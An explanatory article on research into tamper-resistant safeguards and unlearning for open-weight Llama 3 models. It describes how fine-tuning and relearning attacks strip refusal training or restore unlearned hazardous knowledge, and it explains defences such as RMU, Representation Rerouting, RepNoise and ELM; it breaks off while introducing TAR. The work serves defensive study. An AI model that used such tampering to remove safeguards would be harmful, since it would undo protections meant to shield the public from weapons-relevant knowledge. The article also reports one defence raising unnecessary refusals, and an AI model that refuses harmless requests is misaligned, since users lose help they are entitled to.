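# Tamper-resistant safeguards and unlearning on Llama 3 weights

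## Open weights, fine-tuning and how a safeguard is tested

A tamper-resistant safeguard is a change that a developer makes to a language model's weights to stop harmful outputs, and that keeps working after someone else alters those weights. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to text. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for anyone to download, run and modify. Anyone can then train the model further, which may remove a protection that earlier training added. Since 2024, some researchers have been trying to build safeguards that survive further training, while others have been trying to break them. Much of this work uses Llama 3, a family of models from Meta.

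### The Llama 3 releases

Meta published the first two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion (8B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters, on April 18, 2024. Each came in a base version, which continues a text, and an "Instruct" version, which Meta had trained further to hold a conversation and decline harmful requests. Each saved version of a model's weights, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is called a checkpoint. On July 23, 2024, Meta added Llama 3.1, with new 8B and 70B models and a 405B model, and described the work in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The family later extended to version 3.3, with sizes from 1B to 405B, according to the review *LLMs4All* (2025). These models are now old. The 405B model ranked second of 67 tracked models when it came out and now ranks 169th of 248, according to Epoch AI's page *Llama 3.1-405B*. Experiments on Llama 3 are therefore better evidence about methods of protection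 than about how dangerous an open model can be today.

Academic researchers settled on the 8B Instruct model for practical reasons. *Welcome Llama 3*, the launch post from Hugging Face, which hosts the models, recommended the 8B size for development on consumer-size graphics processors. The 405B model, at its normal numerical precision, does not fit in the memory of one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Safeguard studies also need many models, because researchers have to test each method against many attacks. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested 65 altered versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct against 11 kinds of attack. The 8B model also has enough knowledge to be worth protecting. Before any alteration, it scored 70% on their test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%.

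Results from an 8B model may not carry over unchanged to a model many times larger, because size affects how well safety training works. Meta found that its 8B models needed a larger share of safety examples in their training than the 70B models did to reach comparable safety.

### What is left after a download

When a company runs a model on its own servers, users send requests and receive answers but never hold the weights. The company can filter both requests and answers, watch accounts for signs of abuse and close the ones it distrusts. Meta built tools of this kind for Llama, including Llama Guard 3, a separate 8B model that labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe. In Meta's tests on the 405B model, it cut rule-breaking answers by 65% on average, though for English prompts the full filter also roughly doubled the number of harmless requests that went unanswered. Meta (2024) called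 this a "system-level approach" in its April announcement and recommended that developers filter all inputs and outputs.

Meta can only recommend the filter, because it is a separate program that anyone running a downloaded copy of Llama 3 can leave off. Meta also cannot monitor use, since it never sees the traffic, or control access, since there is no account to close. Its licence forbids using the models for weapons development or malware, but it also lets everyone who accepts it modify them, and nothing in the software enforces the prohibition. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call moderation, monitoring and access controls "inapplicable once the weights are open", and count protections inside the weights among the few options that remain.

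### Fine-tuning, refusal training and unlearning

Meta trained Llama 3 in two stages. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across about 15 trillion tokens of text, and acquired most of its knowledge. Post-training then shaped how it uses that knowledge in conversation, largely through fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small dataset. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model.

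In its usual form, fine-tuning starts from a list of prompts *x* and desired answers *a*. It looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes the desired answers as probable as possible, which means making this sum small:

$$\sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid x_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Fine-tuning changes the weights through many small updates, each called a step. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that it adds to them, which takes much less memory. The training formula is the same whether the answers are good or bad, so a model trained on refusals learns to refuse, and one trained on instructions for a crime learns to supply them.

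Refusal training is the standard safeguard. For Llama 3, Meta fine-tuned on examples of good behaviour and then used direct preference optimization, which makes the better of two answers to a prompt more likely relative to the worse. The data included adversarial prompts, which the model should decline, and similar-looking "borderline" prompts, which it should answer helpfully. This training changes how the model uses its knowledge but does not remove that knowledge.

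Unlearning is any training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model, whether or not it succeeds. The best-known methods disrupt the model's internal representations of the topic. The advantage, according to Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *The WMDP Benchmark*, is that a user who tricks an unlearned model into complying still gets nothing useful. They were mainly considering models that stay on a company's servers, and conceded that their method does not prevent open models from relearning the knowledge.

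Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo refusal training. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat, a predecessor of the Llama 3 models, on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. They had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5 and counted the share that received the worst grade. That share rose from 0.3% to 50% after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which took five steps, and to 80% with a hundred examples. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, it rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after fine-tuning on ten examples through OpenAI's service, which cost less than 20 cents. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had stopped refusing in general rather than memorising a few bad answers. Qi and colleagues inferred that safety training of this type makes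 only fairly superficial changes to a model.

They also found that fine-tuning can damage safeguards unintentionally. Fine-tuning the same Llama 2 model on Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions and answers, raised the share of answers given the worst grade from 0.3% to 16.1%.

Llama 3 has the same weakness. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, ran five fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Meta's refusal training in place. Afterwards, prompts designed to extract harmful answers succeeded 72.5% of the time on average.

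### The threat model

A threat model sets out what an attacker and a defender can each do. In the one Tamirisa and colleagues use, the defender is the developer, who acts only once, by building the safeguard into the weights before publishing them. The developer cannot recall or repair copies that people have downloaded. The attacker has every weight and can make any number of attempts, keeping whichever works best.

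A tampering attack is any change to a model's weights or internal activations made to defeat its safeguards. Fine-tuning is the most obvious kind, and a relearning attack is fine-tuning meant to restore knowledge that a developer has suppressed by unlearning. Another kind is pruning, which deletes selected weights. Tamirisa and colleagues restrict their defence to fine-tuning attacks. They also leave out jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make an unmodified model misbehave.

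In Meta's published tests, its red team, the group that attacks a model before release to find faults, concentrated on prompts. Che and colleagues say in a footnote that Meta's reported red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering, though Meta may have run tests it did not publish. Meta also had another argument for release. In a study where teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, those with Llama 3 did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. The study is evidence about how much help these particular models could give, but it did not test how long their refusals would last under tampering, which matters more as open models become more capable.

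The only limit on the attacker is the budget, usually counted in steps or computing time. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. They also set a rough ceiling well below the compute needed for pretraining, because anyone with that much compute could train a model with no safeguards. For Llama 3 8B the ceiling is very high, since Meta reports 1.3 million hours of H100 time for its pretraining, or about 148 years on a single chip. Refusal training on Llama 2 failed after five steps. The range between those two figures is enormous, so a developer who calls a safeguard tamper-resistant has to state how large a budget it withstands. Tamper resistance is how far a safeguard survives tampering within a stated budget while the model stays useful.

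Qi, Wei and their co-authors compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will hold for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. The buyer knows what the test involved and does not take the rating to mean that the safe cannot be opened.

Qi and colleagues also separate two problems that are easy to run together. One is accidental loss, where a well-meaning user adapts a model to some ordinary purpose and weakens its refusals without noticing, as in the Alpaca experiment. They treat this as a matter of average-case safety, so what counts is the typical outcome over typical users. The other is deliberate removal, a matter of worst-case security. If *A* is the set of all attacks within the budget, the number that counts there is

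$$\min_{\text{attack} \in A} \ \text{safety}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big)$$

or in words, how safe the model still is after the most damaging attack in the set. A defence that stops 25 attacks out of 26 has a fine average and still fails, since the attacker needs only the one that works and can pass the resulting weights on to others. Such a defence could still be worth having against accidents. But the Llama 3 research is mostly about deliberate removal, and for that an average over attacks is the wrong summary. The minimum has an awkward property too: testers can try only some of the attacks in *A*, so every published figure for it is an upper bound on the safety that remains.

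### WMDP, MMLU and the recovered share

Researchers need questions about dangerous knowledge to test whether a model has lost it, but publishing truly dangerous questions would help the wrong people. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) therefore covers expert knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it, rather than how to make a weapon. Academics and technical consultants wrote its multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry at a cost of over $200,000. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, while another version has 4,157. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

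Li and colleagues checked whether the public WMDP biology questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge. While compiling the biology questions, they had removed 122 as too sensitive to publish, and they kept these as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private and public sets, both before and after unlearning. This is decent support for the proxy, but only for one subject and one method of unlearning. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need. They don't take a high score to mean that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to put the pieces together into a working plan. Even a low score needs careful interpretation, because Qi, Wei and their co-authors found cases where WMDP accuracy did not track whether a model had lost the knowledge.

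Unlearning methods train on two bodies of text. The forget set holds the knowledge to remove. For biosecurity, Li and colleagues used research papers related to the WMDP questions and kept the questions for the test. The retain set holds material on which the model should behave as before, and Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles. Tamirisa and colleagues also use the same names for test questions, so "forget accuracy" in their results means the score on a WMDP subject.

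The retain set is needed because safety alone is trivial to achieve. As Tamirisa and colleagues point out, a developer could overwrite all the weights with random noise, and the model would resist tampering very well but be worthless. Every safeguard therefore needs a second measurement, of the model's remaining general ability. The usual one is MMLU, a multiple-choice test over 57 subjects from law to college biology. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses WMDP and MMLU, so the older Llama 3 results remain easy to compare with new ones.

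MMLU can miss damage in two ways. Its score is an average, so damage close to the unlearned topic may barely change it. When Li and colleagues applied unlearning for biology and cybersecurity to the model Zephyr-7B, its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores on the virology and computer security questions fell sharply. MMLU is also multiple choice, and a model may still choose correctly among four options after losing the ability to write a coherent paragraph. Che and colleagues therefore gave half the weight in their usefulness measure to MT-Bench, which tests written answers in conversation.

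Raw WMDP scores are hard to compare across studies, because the models start from different levels and the bottom of the scale is 25, not zero. A simple ratio deals with both. The recovered share is the part of the original model's lead over guessing that the attacker gets back:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{score after attack} - 25}{\text{original score} - 25}$$

Suppose a hypothetical model scores 65% on the biology questions. Unlearning lowers the score to 27%, and a relearning attack raises it to 55%. The recovered share is (55 − 25) / (65 − 25), or 75%. The same ratio was 5% before the attack, so the attack accounts for nearly all of the recovery.

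Small differences in this ratio mean little. On a test of about 1,500 questions, a model that guesses every answer will usually score within about two points of 25%, so a slightly negative share is just bad luck in guessing. A one-point change in accuracy also moves the ratio more when the original model scored closer to chance. Tamirisa and colleagues measured the original Llama 3 8B at 70.5% in biosecurity but only 46.4% in cybersecurity, so one point of WMDP accuracy changes the recovered share by about 2 points in biosecurity and nearly 5 in cybersecurity.

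## Unlearning by disrupting internal representations

Llama-3-8B-Instruct converts each token of a text into a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes it through 32 layers, each of which updates the vector using the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called its representation, and the numbers in it are called activations. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. An unlearning method can act on those probabilities or on the representations that later layers use to compute them. Most unlearning methods researchers have tried on Llama 3 act on representations, partly because the simplest way of acting on the probabilities does a lot of damage.

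### Gradient difference

Ordinary training lowers a loss, which is a number that grows when the model gives the training text a low probability. Gradient difference lowers the loss on the retain set as usual and raises it on the forget set. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_R(\theta) - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_F(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights. The terms $\mathcal{L}_R$ and $\mathcal{L}_F$ are the averages of −log *p* over the tokens of the retain set and the forget set, respectively, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. β sets how much forgetting counts. The idea comes from work on continual learning by Bo Liu, Qiang Liu and Peter Stone in 2022. Che and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 in 2025.

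The minus sign causes trouble because it makes training raise −log *p*, which has a minimum of zero but grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so the forgetting is never finished. A model computes *p* from a raw score for each token, called a logit. Ordinary training raises the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − *p*, so the changes shrink as the model improves. Gradient difference lowers the logit in proportion to the same 1 − *p*, which makes the problem worse because the changes grow as training succeeds. The factor is 0.5 when *p* is 50% and 0.99 when *p* is 1%. Training keeps changing weights that the model also needs for ordinary prose. The loss also doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

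On Llama 3, gradient difference lowered the WMDP biology score from 70% to 25%, which is chance level. The score on MT-Bench, which tests written conversation, fell from 7.8 to 1.3 out of 10. The MMLU score fell only from 64% to 52%, since that test is multiple choice. Che and colleagues also read the model's answers and attributed its poor results mainly to a loss of fluency. The retain set can't fully explain this loss, since the other methods they tested used the same Wikipedia text and mostly preserved fluency.

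*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) prevents runaway updates by using a bounded loss on the forget set, −log(1 − *p*), which falls to zero as *p* does. The gradient on the logit is proportional to *p*, so it shrinks as the model stops predicting the text. Unlearning this way still hurt general performance. On Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, it lowered the biology score only from 62.5% to 37.4%, while the score on AGIEval, a set of human exam questions, dropped from 39.5% to 30.2%.

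### RMU

Li and colleagues published Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) with the WMDP benchmark, and most later work on the subject uses it as a comparison. RMU corrupts the representations of forget-set text at one layer so that the layers above receive nothing usable. Its loss does not include the output probabilities.

Before training, the developer picks a layer ℓ and draws a random vector **u**. Each entry of **u** is a random number between 0 and 1, and the developer then rescales the whole vector to length 1 and keeps it fixed. Write $h_\theta(t)$ for the representation of token *t* at layer ℓ in the model under training, and $h_0(t)$ for the representation of the same token in a frozen copy of the original. The forget loss measures how far forget-set representations are from a long vector in the direction of **u**:

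$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\right]$$

The retain loss measures how far retain-set representations have drifted from where they were:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_R}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where α sets how strongly the retain set counts. In these formulas, $D_F$ and $D_R$ are the forget and retain sets, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over their texts, |*x*| is the number of tokens in a text *x*, double bars denote the length of a vector, and *c* sets the length of the target vector.

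The effect comes mostly from the vector's length. Li and colleagues began with a different method, CUT, which steered the activations on hazardous text toward a direction that represented a novice's knowledge. They found that CUT worked because it made the activations larger, and that the direction hardly mattered. Replacing the novice direction with a random one did not reduce performance. They attribute the effect to the later layers having difficulty processing such large activations.

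RMU also takes little compute, because computing the loss requires running only the first ℓ layers of the model, and the developer updates weights only in layer ℓ and the two before it. Changing only three layers might hide knowledge more than remove it, a possibility Li and colleagues raised.

Li and colleagues first applied RMU to three models: Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. On Yi-34B, the biology score fell from 75.3% to 30.7% and the cybersecurity score from 49.7% to 29.0%, while MMLU fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. They also ran three older unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B. None got the biology score below 43.8%, and two of them brought the MT-Bench score under 1.5. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability. The chemistry score is therefore a useful check on whether unlearning affected only the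 targeted subjects, and on Zephyr-7B it stayed at 45.8%.

On topics close to the unlearning target, Yi lost as much as Zephyr had. Its virology score on MMLU fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, while college biology fell only from 88.9% to 84.0%. This is partly because of the retain set. Li and colleagues had assembled one from general biology papers, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles, because text too close to the forget set taught the model the unwanted material again. With only Wikipedia in the retain set, the training includes no examples of virology that the model should keep. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the damage to the way RMU pushes representations, which treats every feature alike, including features that dangerous and harmless topics share, and proposes a more selective version.

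Two other variants change the target vector. Adaptive RMU, by Dang and colleagues, replaces the fixed length *c* with a multiple of the original representation's length, according to the summary in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025). This makes sense because a vector that is enormous in one model may be ordinary in another. Li and colleagues needed a value of *c* more than 40 times larger for Yi and Mixtral than for Zephyr. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that unlearned Zephyr and Mistral models did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, when the random vector was replaced with one associated with truthfulness. So the vector's direction may affect the model's other behavior even if it doesn't matter for forgetting.

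Li and colleagues conceded that unlearned knowledge can be relearned. In their test on Mistral-7B, fine-tuning on the forget set restored the cybersecurity knowledge. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) included RMU on Llama 3 in its comparisons, and Che and colleagues ran it again the next year.

### Representation Rerouting

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) criticized RMU in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, partly because *c* has to be tuned. Their alternative, Representation Rerouting, has no target vector. It only requires the new representation of harmful text to have nothing in common with the old one. They call the family of methods "circuit breakers" because the methods are meant to interrupt the model while it is producing a harmful answer.

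The measure of having something in common is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposite. With $h_\theta$ and $h_0$ as before, the rerouting loss and the retain loss are

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{h_\theta \cdot h_0}{\lVert h_\theta\rVert\,\lVert h_0\rVert}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h_\theta - h_0\rVert$$

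The first applies to harmful text and the second to the retain set. The dot stands for the sum of the products of matching entries. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so the loss stops falling once the vectors are at right angles. The total loss at step *k* of *K* is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{k}{2K}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{k}{2K}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

where α scales the whole. At the start nearly all the weight is on breaking the harmful representations. By the last step the two terms count equally, so the training spends its later part repairing whatever else it has disturbed. Zou and colleagues trained LoRA matrices with this loss, using the representations at layers 10 and 20.

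Zou and colleagues developed the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama 3 refuses most harmful requests, and when it refuses, it never enters the internal state that the training is supposed to disrupt. They therefore removed the requests from many training examples and kept only the harmful answers. They also added examples of refusals to the retain set so that the training would not erode the refusal behavior Meta had trained into the model.

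Representation Rerouting was a defence against harmful answers in general, and its first tests did not use WMDP. In tests by Zou and colleagues, it reduced Llama 3's compliance with harmful requests made without a jailbreak from 12.4% to 1.2%. For the Mistral model, which had much weaker refusal training, compliance fell from 57.8% to 4.9%. Llama 3's MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on six standard tests from 68.8% to 68.3%. The increase in its unnecessary refusals was more noticeable, from 2.2% to 6.2% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

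Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's loss in the same set-up, but training did not converge. This is some evidence that the cosine loss is easier to work with, though they were using RMU for a broader purpose than Li and colleagues intended.

The paper makes strong claims for robustness, but they concern attackers who do not retrain the weights. The attacks in its main evaluation alter the prompt, the opening words of the answer, or the activations while the model runs. The claim that the method generalises to unseen attacks therefore does not cover fine-tuning.

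### What the two losses do to one vector

Suppose a model's representations had two entries instead of 4,096, and the original representation of a forget-set token was (3, 4), which has length 5. If RMU uses the unit vector **u** = (0.8, 0.6) and *c* = 20, its target is (16, 12). At the start of training, the RMU forget loss is (3 − 16)² + (4 − 12)² = 233, and the rerouting loss is 1 because any vector has a cosine of 1 with itself. The table gives both losses for some representations that training could produce.

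| New representation | Length | RMU forget loss | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), unchanged | 5 | 233 | 1 |
| (16, 12), the RMU target | 20 | 0 | 0.96 |
| (5, 0), partly turned | 5 | 265 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3), at a right angle | 5 | 369 | 0 |
| (−3, −4), reversed | 5 | 617 | 0 |

RMU makes the vector four times as long but in this case barely turns it, so the rerouting loss hardly changes. Rerouting turns the vector through a right angle and can leave its length unchanged, which gives a higher RMU loss than leaving the vector as it was. The last row shows why the rerouting loss includes a ReLU. Without it, training would continue past the right angle until the vector was reversed, where the loss would be −1. A reversed vector contains exactly the same information as the original, and a later layer could recover it by flipping the signs.

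Suppose the vector for a harmless token in the retain set moves from (1, 2) to (1.1, 1.9). RMU's retain loss is the squared distance, 0.02, and the rerouting version is the plain distance, about 0.14. Minimizing either loss moves the vector back toward (1, 2).

A two-dimensional picture exaggerates the contrast between RMU and rerouting. Two unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are nearly always close to perpendicular, so RMU's random target usually turns a representation as well as lengthening it. Rerouting often lengthens representations too, although its loss does not depend on length. When Zou and colleagues gave their rerouted Llama 3 model the opening of a harmful answer, the cosine similarity between its representations and the original model's changed sharply from layer 10 onward, and they report that the lengths often rose dramatically as well.

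### RepNoise

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) designed RepNoise for the case where an attacker has the weights and fine-tunes them. They first built it on Llama-2-7b-chat and trained the model against harmful questions and answers.

Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}$$

The first two terms are gradient difference again. The stability term is the ordinary training loss on harmless text, the ascent term is the same loss on harmful text, and β sets how strongly training raises the latter. The third term, with weight α, is the new one:

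$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \text{KL}\big(p(Z \mid X)\ \Vert\ \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

*X* is a harmful text and *Z* is its representations. $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is noise whose entries are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they match. It is hard to compute for real representations, so Rosati and colleagues instead use a measure that compares samples from the two distributions at every layer. RMU pushes the representations of all hazardous text toward one point at one layer, while RepNoise tries to scatter them at random throughout the network.

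The argument for the noise term comes from information theory. Raising the loss on harmful text makes the model's output *Y* a poor guide to harmful continuations, but the representations underneath can still hold everything needed to produce them. Mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Z*), measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Since the output depends on the text only through the representations, it can't reveal more about the text than they do:

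$$I(X; Y) \leq I(X; Z)$$

If the representations of harmful text are indistinguishable from noise, the right-hand side is zero, and no later layer can recover what is missing.

The inequality holds for a model with fixed weights, so it does not establish resistance to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also change the layers that produce *Z*, which still receive the text itself. Rosati and colleagues try to address this with a theorem showing that the starting weights from which training is least likely to produce a harmful model are those that minimise *I*(*X*; *Z*). The proof relies on a simplified approximation of how training moves through the space of possible weights, so it is better taken as motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

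Rosati and colleagues measured the probability of harmful text at each layer of the trained model, and the results fit the intended mechanism. After training with only the first two terms, the probability fell mostly in the last layers. With the noise term added, it fell fairly evenly across the layers, which they take as a sign of a deeper change.

RepNoise has no effect on a safety-trained model's behaviour until someone tampers with the model, so results from before any attack can only show the method's drawbacks. The average harmfulness score of the model's answers was 0.05 with and without RepNoise. The drawbacks were small, with MMLU falling from 46% to 45% and no score on six other standard tests moving by more than two points. The protected model also learned harmless tasks as well as the original did, which matters for open weights because people download them largely to adapt them.

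Rosati and colleagues claimed that RepNoise withstands fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, while gradient difference does not. But they acknowledged that a more determined attacker can still break the defence, as can one whose harmful examples come from a different dataset than the defender's. Gandikota and colleagues also applied RepNoise to Llama 3 in their 2024 comparisons.

### Latent adversarial training

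RMU trains the model on unmodified forget-set text. Someone trying to extract the knowledge will push the model into states that did not occur during that training. Latent adversarial training is meant to prepare the model for this by perturbing its latent (internal) activations, rather than the input text, during training. Sheshadri and colleagues combined it with several existing methods, including RMU.

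Each round of training on the forget set has two parts. In the first, an algorithm searches for a disturbance δ to add to the activations just before the RMU layer, and chooses the one that most helps the model to predict the hazardous text:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_F(\theta, \delta)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_F(\theta, \delta)$ is the ordinary loss on forget-set text with δ added, and ε limits how large the disturbance may be. The second part updates the weights with the usual RMU loss, except that the forget term now uses the disturbed representation:

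$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta(t;\, \delta^{*}) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The model must map hazardous text to the random target even when its internal activations are perturbed to restore the knowledge. Activations on the retain set are not perturbed. Earlier versions of the technique were untargeted, so the perturbation only made the model worse at its intended task. Sheshadri and colleagues use perturbations that elicit a specific unwanted behaviour.

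The unlearning experiments used Zephyr-7B. Adding the disturbances to RMU lowered the cybersecurity score from 28.4% to 24.4%, but also lowered MMLU by 1.2 points and AGIEval by 2.1. Adding them to the bounded version of gradient ascent had a much larger effect, lowering the biology score from 37.4% to 26.9%. The paper used Llama 3 8B only for refusal training. The combined method reduced compliance with plain harmful requests from 8.6% to zero, but refusal training alone also did this, and the combined method lowered MMLU by about two and a half points.

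They claimed only that adding latent adversarial training to RMU makes an unlearned model harder to restore by fine-tuning than RMU alone does. They also wrote that relearning remained surprisingly easy in every case, and that their results support but do not confirm the idea that the method removes the mechanisms behind a behaviour. Che and colleagues later applied the same combination to unlearning on Llama 3.

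### ELM, which trains on the output

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), from Gandikota and colleagues, returns to working with output probabilities. It fixes the main defect of gradient difference, which never specifies what the model should produce in place of the forgotten text. ELM gives the model a target probability for every possible next token, based roughly on what the same model would write if it were less of an expert.

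The method gets these targets from the model itself. It runs each forget-set text through the original model three times: once as it stands, once after a sentence attributing the text to an expert on the dangerous topic (call this $c_-$), and once after a sentence attributing it to a novice ($c_+$). The target for the next token $x_t$, given the preceding tokens $x_{<t}$, is

$$P_{\text{erased}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

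*P* is the original model's probability, η sets the strength of the effect, and ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. The formula raises the probability of tokens that the novice sentence makes more likely and lowers the probability of tokens that the expert sentence makes more likely.

Suppose three tokens could come next, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After the expert sentence, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and after the novice sentence they are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With η = 1, the formula multiplies the original probabilities by 0.25, 3.33 and 6. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives targets of about 0.09, 0.57 and 0.34. The technical term an expert would have used goes from most likely to least likely, and the model still has a sensible distribution to learn.

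ELM then trains LoRA matrices in the early layers to reproduce these targets on the forget set and the original probabilities on the retain set. Both losses are cross-entropies, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For smaller models, Gandikota and colleagues add a third loss, which trains the model on passages generated from the target probabilities, because the first two alone sometimes led to incoherent text. They could omit this loss for the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. They suggest that larger models distinguish expert from novice writing more precisely, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

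ELM was applied to models including Zephyr-7B and three from the Llama 3 family. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it lowered the biology score from 71.3% to 32.2% and the cybersecurity score from 46.7% to 27.2%, while MMLU fell from 63.7% to 61.6%. Without the third loss, ELM lowered the 70B model's biology score from 82.4% to 32.1%. This is one of the few unlearning results on a Llama 3 model larger than 8B.

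Gandikota and colleagues say that ELM also writes more fluently about the erased topic than RMU and RepNoise do. They measure this by perplexity, which is higher when a second model assigns the text a lower probability. Their results support the claim on Zephyr-7B, where ELM scores 10.9 and RMU 24.8, but do not establish it for Llama 3. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ELM scores 7.4 and RMU 3.0. RMU's lower score may not mean that it wrote better, since endless repetition also gets a low perplexity and RMU had left much more of the knowledge in place in that experiment.

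Robustness is one of the four qualities that Gandikota and colleagues want from an unlearning method. They define it as resistance to adversarial attacks such as GCG, an automated search for jailbreak prompts, and do not include resistance to fine-tuning.

### Results on Llama 3 before any attack

These methods were first tested on different models, so their original results are hard to compare. Che and colleagues used each method to remove biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same forget set, saved eight checkpoints per method, and reported the one with the best unlearning score. To calculate the score, they subtracted the drop in general usefulness from the drop in WMDP accuracy, then divided by the largest possible drop in WMDP accuracy. An unmodified model scores 0, and a model that is reduced to guessing on biology but loses no general usefulness scores 1.

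| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 64% | 7.8 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 52% | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 59% | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 60% | 7.1 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 59% | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 61% | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 59% | 7.6 | 0.95 |

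Representation Rerouting and ELM perform best and score almost equally, although Representation Rerouting acts on representations and ELM acts on outputs. Using a target that the model can reach without losing fluency seems to matter more than where in the network the loss applies. RMU removes as much knowledge as either method but lowers the MT-Bench score by a full point. Adding latent adversarial training does not improve RMU here as it did on Zephyr. The model keeps about 16% of its original advantage over random guessing, compared with 2% for RMU alone, though it writes slightly better.

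The same method can score very differently when another team runs it. When Gandikota and colleagues ran RMU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the biology score fell only to 46.2%, which leaves 46% of the model's original lead over random guessing. Their RepNoise run lowered the score only to 59.9%, which leaves 75%. The difference is most likely due to tuning, since Che and colleagues adjusted each method's settings for Llama 3 until it unlearned well. Both methods are known to be sensitive to their settings. Zou and colleagues complained of this in RMU, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledged it in their own RepNoise. A poor score for either method as a baseline in another paper may therefore reflect the settings more than the method.

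## Training against simulated attacks: the TAR method

Most unlearning methods check a model only with the weights it has during training, so nothing ensures that the model stays safe after an attacker changes them. In August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues published Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method that simulates the attacker's fine-tuning during the developer's training. The developer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model, measures how the attacked copy handles hazardous text, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In a talk on the work, co-author Mantas Mazeika described TAR as adversarial training in which the adversary changes the parameters instead of the inputs.

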